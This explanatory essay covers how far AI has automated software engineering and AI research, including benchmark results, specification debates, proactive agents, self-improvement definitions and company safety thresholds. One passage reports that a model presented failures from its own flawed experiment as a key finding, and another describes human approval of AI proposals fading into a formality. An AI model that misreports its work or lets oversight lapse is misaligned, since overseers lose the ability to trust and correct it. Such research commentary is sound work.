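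The time horizon on METR's benchmark rose from 30 seconds to 40 hours, a factor of 4,800, in under four years. Unrealistic tasks can't explain away a change of that size, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But a given horizon is easy to misread. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not equal eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because its human testers knew no more about each project than a new hire would.

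### Passing tests and being accepted

In March, METR (2026) studied how often code that passes automated tests would satisfy the people responsible for it. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which automated tests grade a model's changes to the code. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main version. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

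The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

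Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters if someone has to maintain the code for years. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only in style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on style.

These were small jobs, and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit, and thinks better prompting could close much of it. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. But a model could still pass every automated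 test and be a worse engineer than the person it was meant to replace.

### Real work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish results for tasks that their own staff needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of agents working without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, which is software engineering in the ordinary sense, though a difficult kind.

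OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, compared with tasks of about a week in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger difference at 80% success. By Naam's adjusted estimate, agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trends imply. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

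Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length. A specialist can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same task would be much shorter when measured inside a company. Messier tasks could plausibly explain the remaining factor of three or four.

OpenAI's figures on the pace of improvement are less discouraging than Naam suggests. Its agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at their March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. Agents are improving quickly at real work, though perhaps more slowly than on METR's benchmark.

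Some practitioners think models have already reached this threshold. Latent Space, a publication for people who build products with AI, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of when the model came out in September, and placed it among models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Such a trial shows that a model is useful to experts who choose the tasks and review the results, but not what would happen without those experts.

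### Evidence from other kinds of work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could replace its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that Epoch is not 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

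GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. Errors like this are a serious obstacle to removing the supervisor, because a system that mistakes a flaw in its own experiment for a finding won't detect that anything needs fixing.

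In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

AI systems were also poor judges of work on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. When the researchers tried AI judges instead, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the highest success rate, as assessed by human judges, rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. AI still does far worse on these projects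 than on software, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in coding doesn't carry over to other work.

Other results support the view that software is special. Epoch's models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

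A model's skill at software can also differ from its skill at other work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet the paper calls it bad at software engineering. That combination would be surprising if engineering drew on the same general ability as everything else.

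The evidence fits a lag better than either extreme. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of the one for software, and both double every 3.6 months, that work is between six and seven doublings behind, or about two years. A thousandfold gap would mean three years. On those assumptions, the forum engineer's five years would be long enough for most office work to follow software. The calculation is least reliable for work that depends on judgement, where developers have no quick feedback to train on and METR has only begun to measure progress.

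## Removing the need to tell computers what to do

An AI that could do an engineer's whole job would still need someone to give it the job. Some people therefore place the singularity one step later, when nobody has to tell a computer what to do. A programmer expressed this view in an online discussion on 2 February 2022, the day DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced a system for solving programming contest problems. Others in the discussion were wondering how long their careers would last.

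The programmer answered that scripts, libraries and compilers had always existed to get machines to do work so that people didn't have to. An AI that understood a problem and wrote the whole application would be little more than a "super-compiler", since someone would still have to instruct it, and that person would be programming in a new, very high-level language. The programmer added that if no one needed to tell the computer what to do, that would be what some people call the singularity.

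The argument assumes that a program is useful only if it does what somebody wants, that a machine can learn what people want only from people, and that giving a machine this information is programming, whatever the language. If all three premises hold, programming can end only if machines learn what people want without anyone having to explain it, or if human wishes stop determining what machines do.

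The third premise is the weakest. Another participant suggested that users might instruct the machine themselves, if it could follow a long enough conversation. An office manager who describes a problem to a contractor isn't programming, and it would be odd to call it programming just because the contractor is a machine. A third participant thought software was unlikely to meet clients and interpret their needs within 15 to 40 years, so programmers would have to keep translating for them. AI models could hold such conversations by 2026, though imperfectly. Programmers may therefore lose their role as go-betweens long before people stop giving computers instructions.

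### Method, behaviour and goal

People can tell a computer their goal, the behaviour they require, or the method to use. For a program that schedules a hospital's operating rooms, the goal might be fewer idle hours. The required behaviour, which a specification states, might include never booking a surgeon into two rooms at once. The method is how the program does this, including how it searches through the possible schedules.

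For one common kind of task, retrieving records from a database, people stopped supplying the method decades ago, and nothing like a singularity followed. With SQL, a query language from the 1970s, a person describes the records they want and the database works out how to find them. D. Richard Hipp, who created the database SQLite, recalls that companies had previously paid expensive COBOL programmers to write all that code. He says programmers didn't go away, and their job just "changed a little bit" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

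AI has now extended this to most kinds of software. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people still give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method. The company compares this to how its employees' work changes with experience. A new engineer is given a specific task, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced one is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

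Claude now does much of the work in the middle of this range. In May 2026, it succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. But Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement when Claude has to choose the goals itself.

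The division of labour looks similar among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the main decisions in each session and counted choices about the aim, general approach and standard for finishing as planning, and choices about files, code and commands as execution. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. So they left some of the planning to Claude, including part of what people would supply under the super-compiler argument. The study excludes work Claude does without a person in the conversation, where people's share of decisions is presumably lower.

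In the same study, users' knowledge of the task mattered much more than whether they were programmers. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met Anthropic's strictest standard of success 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met the standard 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. By Anthropic's definition, an accountant who has never used Python can still be an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. These results support the claim that machines still need good instructions, but they don't show that programmers will be the ones giving them.

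One difficulty with this scale is that one person's goal can be another's method. The hospital's scheduling team may aim to reduce idle hours, but for the director that is only one way to treat more patients, and hiring another surgeon might work better. A system given the director's goal gets less guidance than one given the team's, though in both cases people supply "only the goal". Saying that people no longer supply the method therefore means little without saying how broad the goal is.

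### The case that specification is permanent

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, argued in the late 1970s in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that instructing machines in ordinary language wouldn't make life easier. He pointed out that moving the boundary between person and machine can change the total work, because communicating across the boundary is work too, and a badly chosen boundary can give both sides more to do. Formal symbols are valuable because a few simple rules for handling them exclude many kinds of nonsense. Dijkstra thought ordinary language feels natural because it makes it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

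Dijkstra also suspected that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. They were hard to build, but about 235,000 people in Anthropic's sample were able to use one. He was closer to right that ordinary language can hide nonsense. Hospital managers could easily agree in a meeting to keep every operating room full and one room free for emergencies, but anyone who wrote both rules in formal notation would see at once that they conflict. The managers don't have to write the notation themselves, because an AI can translate their request into formal rules, find the conflict and ask which rule matters more. People may therefore always benefit from formal precision, even when an AI supplies it.

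The software engineer Fred Brooks made a deeper objection in his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which lie in the problem itself. Better languages and faster computers remove accidental difficulties. Unless those make up more than nine-tenths of the work, removing all of them can't make programmers ten times as productive. Brooks thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification, and much of the work is finding errors in the specification.

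Like Rich and Waters, Brooks thought clients can't fully specify a program before they have tried some versions of it. If that is right, a machine can't get a full specification just by understanding what clients say, because they don't have one yet.

Others have since applied the argument to AI. In *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, Shore told worried programmers that the core of their work was analysing what people want and expressing solutions clearly. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the blogger fffej describes asking a colleague to put a case study on the web, only for the colleague to publish fffej's own email as a downloadable file. If a person can misunderstand such a simple request, fffej suggests, there is little hope for a prompt such as "build me a CRM" (a system for managing customer relations). Andrew Ng wrote in *Open Questions About the Future of Software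 Engineering*, before an April 2026 conference, that deciding what to build was becoming more of a bottleneck than building it.

Ng's observation fits the evidence from Anthropic, but it doesn't show that people must always make the decisions. When machines speed up part of a job, the rest takes up a larger share of the time, whether or not machines can eventually do that too. The misunderstood email isn't decisive either, because it shows the value of a better listener as much as the need for a better instruction. A more sensible colleague would have known what "put this on the web" meant, or would have asked.

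Brooks's argument also gives some grounds for expecting AI to help. His remedy for clients who don't know what they want was to build rough versions quickly and let them try these. AI can build such prototypes with very little effort, so surgeons could try five scheduling programs in an afternoon and say what they dislike about each. Easier coding therefore speeds up part of the essential work as well. There may be a drawback, since fffej used to discover that an idea was bad while struggling to code it, and no longer has that struggle. But a client who only wants a usable program doesn't need to learn that way.

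### A request to sort some records

A small example shows how much a short instruction can leave out. Suppose an office manager asks an AI to sort the customer records by name. The request leaves at least ten yes/no choices open:

1. Should surnames come before first names in the ordering?
2. Should the list run from A to Z?
3. Should capital and small letters count as the same?
4. Should É count as E?
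5. Should "van Dijk" go under D?
6. Should companies appear among the people?
7. Should records with no name go last?
8. Should customers with the same name stay in their present order?
9. Should the program merge duplicate records?
10. Should it overwrite the original file?

Each of the ten choices doubles the number of possible programs, so 2^10, or 1,024, programs fit the request. In a programming language, the manager would have to settle every choice or accept the language's default. An AI can guess instead. If each guess is independent and has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

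Larger programs leave far more choices for the AI to guess. With a hundred choices, the same accuracy would produce a fully correct program only 0.6% of the time. To get all hundred right as often as it got all ten right, the AI would need to guess each one correctly about 99.5% of the time. An AI that is good at guessing what people want can therefore still often get some part of a program wrong.

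The calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, the guesses are related. Someone who wants capitals ignored probably wants accents ignored too, so mistakes tend to occur together and spoil fewer programs. Second, many mistakes do little or no harm. The rule for customers with the same name makes no difference if every name is unique, and the manager can easily correct a list that runs from Z to A, although overwriting the only copy of the file is more serious.

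The example also supports part of the claim that specification can't vanish. The program will settle all ten choices one way or another, and settling them to suit the manager requires information about what the manager wants. That information can come from sources other than the manager's instructions. Most offices want their lists to run from A to Z, for example, and an AI trained on a great deal of human writing already has that information. People need to supply only what is unusual about their wishes, and they can do so by showing examples, answering questions, or behaving in ways that a machine can observe.

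### Training, asking and watching

The computer scientist Matt Welsh predicted in *The End of Programming* that trained AI systems would replace most hand-written software, and that AI would write the few simple programs still needed. Engineers would show a very large model a few examples, rather than give it rules, and let it work out the rest. The office manager could show the AI one correctly sorted list. If the list included cases such as companies, accented names and missing names, it would settle many of the choices without anyone stating a rule. But if it had no accented names, someone would have to notice that the choice about É was still open.

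Welsh expected most of the intellectual work to be finding the right examples, training data and ways to judge the results. These are also ways of telling a machine what to do. Welsh therefore describes a future in which programs are no longer written, or no longer written by people, but people still decide what the machine should learn.

An AI that is unsure about a few of the choices can also greatly improve its chances by asking about those. Suppose it is 99% sure of seven of the sorting choices and 85% sure of the other three, which still averages about 95%. If it guesses all ten, it gets everything right about 57% of the time. If it asks about the three doubtful ones, that rises to 93%. The AI has to pick the right questions, though. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, tests a possible question by generating programs for the different answers and checking whether the programs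 behave differently. If they don't, the agent doesn't need to ask.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much asking questions helps AI models on realistic programming jobs. Its 100 tasks were built from software projects on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had earned at least $4,000. A model received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then had to build the software alone. As with the sorting program, nearly correct software wasn't enough, because failing a single test meant failing the whole task.

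| Model | No questions | After questions | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The results in the first column are probably too low as a measure of how well models guess. The tests require details such as how to start the program and how to format its output, and the models could learn some of these only from the client. Most of the improvement from asking questions is still likely to be real. For these two models, asking closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between their results with no questions and with full requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main test, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

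The test is easier than real work in one important respect, because the simulated client answers from a complete list of requirements, which Brooks's clients don't have. In the real conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later. Clients may have discovered some of those later requirements only when they saw the work, in which case even good questions at the start would have missed them.

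Models ask such questions in ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Someone who works this way gives fewer instructions and answers more questions.

The most ambitious systems try to act without being asked. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) define proactive help as action that anticipates a person's needs without an explicit request. Such help can include preparing material, suggesting a step, or carrying out the step without confirmation. Researchers are gathering large datasets for these systems. *Act2Intention* (2026) pairs about 72,500 intentions of phone users with more than 700,000 actions in 52 apps. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that observes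 one user and briefly summarizes what that user is trying to do and when they want help. The assistant is instructed not to treat a recurring task as a preference, which is sensible because someone who sorts customer records every Monday may hate doing it.

Inferring goals has proved harder than following instructions. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that sees a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's message that the soap has run out, and adds soap to the list. They tested models on 143 tasks of this kind, with another model playing the user. The best two, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 42% of the time, and Claude succeeded on all four attempts at only 18% of the tasks. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

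People may keep giving instructions after machines have stopped needing them, because a machine that guesses well may still annoy them. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after the assistant intervened too much or too little for the person's liking, even if this happened only once and the assistant had done the task correctly. Going back to the preferred behaviour didn't always restore trust.

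### Three ways the telling could end

"Nobody needs to tell the computer what to do" could describe three different situations. They differ in what people still contribute.

| End state | What people still contribute | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People needn't give details | A goal, perhaps in one sentence | An administrator mentions idle rooms, and the AI does the rest |
| People needn't state goals | Wishes, which the AI infers | The AI notices the idle rooms and offers a new schedule before anyone complains |
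| People no longer choose the goals | Nothing that settles the matter | The AI decides what the operating rooms are for, whatever the staff want |

Current systems are well on the way to not needing details from people, and have begun to infer goals. A software engineer who blogs as Veselin wonders whether a "software singularity" might arrive once machines can immediately build anything that people can specify. That threshold is less demanding than any of the three, because someone would still have to write the specification.

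None of the three would be a singularity in Vinge's sense of greater-than-human intelligence. Capable people already work from a one-sentence request, and a good assistant buys the soap without being asked. A machine that did the same would be as competent as they are, but not necessarily more so. Even a machine that chose its own goals could be quite stupid. Conversely, a machine far more intelligent than any human might do nothing until given a task, so Vinge's singularity could arrive while people were still telling computers what to do.

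Whether a person has to state the goal hardly matters for an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, who heads the research institute at Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI system that people can tell to "make a better version of yourself" and leave to do it. A person would still give that instruction, but giving it would take only a few seconds, so removing that step would save almost no time. It would matter more how many of the decisions below that goal the AI could make well, such as which experiments to run and when to abandon an idea. An assistant that could infer what people wanted without being told, such as what to put on their shopping lists, might contribute nothing to AI research.

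If "singularity" means accelerating change, as it does for Kurzweil, no longer having to give computers detailed instructions would be one more step in a series that includes compilers and SQL. It might make technology advance faster, but it wouldn't mark a special point on the curve of progress. The mathematical sense concerns only the shape of a growth curve, so it doesn't depend on who gives the instructions.

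The loss of human control over machines' goals comes closest to the older idea of a singularity as a break in human affairs that nobody can see past. A weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win because they know its designers built it to win. Similarly, people can predict something about a very capable AI if they know its goals, even if they can't foresee its methods. If machines pursued goals that no person had chosen, forecasters would lose that source of knowledge too. To cause such a break, the machines would also have to be powerful enough for their choices to shape human life.

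This threshold would be hard to date, because people could gradually give up choosing the goals. Nathani and colleagues' assistant asks for approval before it acts, to protect the user's autonomy. In their test, the simulated users accepted 78% of Claude's proposals. If an assistant became so reliable that real users accepted 99.9%, many would stop reading the proposals, and their approval would become a formality without anyone having decided to hand over control. Counting approvals wouldn't show whether people still chose the goals, so a better check would be whether the AI drops a plan when someone rejects it.

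## Automating AI research itself

Most software has no effect on how good AI is. If machines wrote every program that a bank uses, the bank would save money, but next year's AI models would be no better. The feedback loop that Good described requires machines to build better versions of themselves. Many writers therefore focus less on programming in general than on AI R&D, the programming and research that AI companies do to produce their next models.

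This threshold covers a smaller part of the software industry, but it requires skill at research, which most programmers never need. An AI could reach it while still being bad at interviewing surgeons or maintaining an old payment system. AI research might therefore be automated before or after ordinary software engineering.

In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better model for its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A company can also run many copies of a model. If a model matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

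### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it were trained on easy problems before hard ones. A full training run can take three months or more, so the researcher first trains two small models on the same problems, one with the easy problems first and one in random order. If the first model scores higher, someone has to decide whether the difference is real and whether it would hold for a much larger model. The company risks a full training run only after that decision.

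| Stage | What coding skill covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Very little | Whether this idea deserves a test before hundreds of others |
| Code | Sorting the problems and building the two training programs | Which comparison would answer the question |
| Experiment | Starting the runs and repairing them when they crash | The computing power and time that the runs need |
| Interpretation | Statistics and charts | Whether the gain is real and would survive at a larger scale |
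| Full training run | Software that divides the work among thousands of chips | Whether the idea is worth months of the company's computing power |

Anthropic uses "engineering" to mean coding, infrastructure and supervising training runs, and "research" to mean choosing and interpreting experiments. AI researchers interviewed by Owen (2024) for *Automation of AI R&D* judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far it has been.

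Claude performs best when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

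Faster coding doesn't help a company choose which experiments to run. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas, 20 of which would improve its models, and enough computing power to test 100. If it chose at random, it would find two of the 20 on average. A team whose choices were five times as likely to be good would find ten. Writing the code for all 100 tests instantly would change neither number. But if better code made each test run twice as fast, the company could test 200 ideas and would find four on average, even choosing at random. Coding skill can therefore make up for some bad choices, though in this example a team that chooses well still finds more.

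Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste", and Anthropic has tried to measure it. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time the following April.

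Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better taste than they do. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The 13-point rise is more informative, since the human choices stayed the same.

Claude has also run a whole research project. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matches what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and 100% matches what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

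However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Poor transfer is a serious obstacle to automating the full research cycle. An AI that is excellent at raising a score on small models could produce many discoveries that stop working at full scale, and someone would still have to work out which ones hold up.

Anthropic doubts that the missing judgement will hold progress back much. Major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude does this kind of work well. The company estimates that setting direction makes up less than 10% of the work. If it made up 5% and machines did everything else instantly, people could direct at most 20 times as much research as before, according to Amdahl's law. A year's research would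 then take about 18 days, which would meet the usual definition of an intelligence explosion even though people still chose every direction.

The calculation ignores computing power and assumes that people can make 20 times as many decisions equally well. There are already signs that people are struggling to keep up. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that time may come from sessions that people left open. But the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

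### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People often call AI's contribution to better AI "recursive self-improvement", and they disagree about whether it has begun mainly because they define it differently. Two METR researchers sorted out the definitions in a July 2026 note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. The definitions all involve feedback, in which more capable models help to improve models, but they differ on how much feedback is required.

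Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which AI helps to improve AI. METR lists Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the forum LessWrong as using it this way. By this standard, recursive self-improvement has certainly begun, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But this standard is very weak. Computer chips have long run the tools that engineers use to design better chips, and nobody calls that a singularity.

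The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so AI's abilities would have to double in less and less time, for example in twelve months, then ten, then eight. Outsiders could check for this from a series of test results, without knowing who did the research. But the answer depends on the scale. If one test score is the logarithm of another, the same models could show linear growth on the first and exponential growth on the second, so anyone using this definition has to say what is growing.

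Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic set a different condition, that an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They say this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Their definition concerns who does the work rather than how fast it goes. A system that took five years to build each successor alone would qualify, even though AI would be improving more slowly than it does now. If a company's researchers worked 20 times faster with AI, that would not meet the condition, because people would still be involved.

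Accounts of the same facts can seem to conflict because writers define recursive self-improvement differently. In May 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". The two statements are compatible because Axios meant feedback of any strength, while Anthropic meant full autonomy.

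METR's researchers decided not to use the term in a technical sense, and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it could keep AI progress accelerating without more outside inputs. These are better questions for anyone interested in an intelligence explosion, because neither a little feedback nor full autonomy guarantees one.

### From automated coder to automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, treats coding and research as separate milestones. An automated coder would replace only a leading project's coding staff, whereas a superhuman AI researcher could also do the work of its best researchers, including deciding what to try. In the group's model, the main difference between the two is research taste. Once machines do all the coding, further acceleration depends largely on how quickly they learn to choose better experiments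 and on the computing power available to run them.

How long the second step would take is much less certain than the order of the two steps. Anthropic suspects that models may lack taste for a while and then acquire it, as they did with the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Its 129 test moments give this some support. But models failed when METR had them design new tests, which takes much the same judgement as designing a good experiment. Taste also lacks the quick feedback that makes coding easy to train, although an AI company has records of thousands of past experiments that models could learn from.

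Forecasts for automated research cluster around 2027 and 2028, though they don't all describe the same event. Clark puts the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. A system that can complete such projects might still be unable to choose which ones to start.

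### Thresholds that AI companies have set

AI companies include thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, and crossing one is meant to prompt stronger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 each had two such thresholds.

| Threshold | Requirement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As much benefit as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to existing staff |
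| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Ability or speed |
| Anthropic, lower | The ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Replacement of staff |
| Anthropic, higher | The ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, which combines computing power with better algorithms | Speed |

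The speed thresholds match the idea of an intelligence explosion most closely. At five times the 2024 pace, a year's progress would take a little over ten weeks. The replacement threshold is a looser match, because a company could automate all its entry-level researchers and gain little if it lacked computing power or good ideas. But speed is a late signal. By the time a company has measured several months of fivefold progress, it has already made more than a year's worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's alternative test of ability is useful for this reason.

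"Dramatic acceleration" was also the vaguest of these phrases, and people can reasonably disagree about when it applies. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed that threshold.

Evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers doesn't show that it can't speed up their work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If AI helps each of a laboratory's hundred researchers get twice as much done, the laboratory's output can double without AI replacing any of them.

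Making staff more productive also does not speed up overall progress by the same factor. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it currently did to double overall progress. Staff estimated that AI already made them four times as productive, so they would have to become about 40 times as productive as they were without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very doubtful and guesses that progress would double if researchers did all their work about five times faster. It adds that the AI Futures Project's model would apparently put the figure at about eight.

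Whether the right figure is closer to five or 40 depends on how much progress relies on people's work and how much on computing power, which faster staff don't supply. If five is right, a company whose staff honestly report a fourfold gain is close to doubling its pace, but the same report means very little if the figure is 40. The writer also doubts that the reported gain is a true fourfold speedup, so a high self-reported gain doesn't show whether a company has crossed a speed threshold.

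### Claude's share of the research at Anthropic

The most direct published figure for the automation of AI research comes from Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Chan et al.) reports that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The paper also includes data on how well Anthropic oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

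"Autonomously" slightly overstates AI's role in the 26%. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the 26% is work at AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads". At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's R&D was at AL3 or above.

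None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, which requires a system to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involvement. Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement requires this for the entire development of a new model, so the 26% does not mean that a quarter of the progress toward it has been made.

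Anthropic produced the number by examining internal records of its work, including Slack messages and other documents. This method covers real work rather than a benchmark, but written records may poorly reflect some kinds of research, such as a conversation in which two people abandon a bad idea before anyone writes about it. If Claude leads well-documented tasks more often than others, the number will overstate Claude's share of the work.

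The share also has the same weakness as percentages of AI-written code, because it rises when AI does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so some of their work was probably of this kind.

Even with these problems, the growth is striking. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* puts the share that Claude led in February at zero, so it rose to about a quarter in six months. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Six months is a short record for such a forecast. The share also can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and it will slow early if the remaining tasks are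 the ones that need the most judgement.

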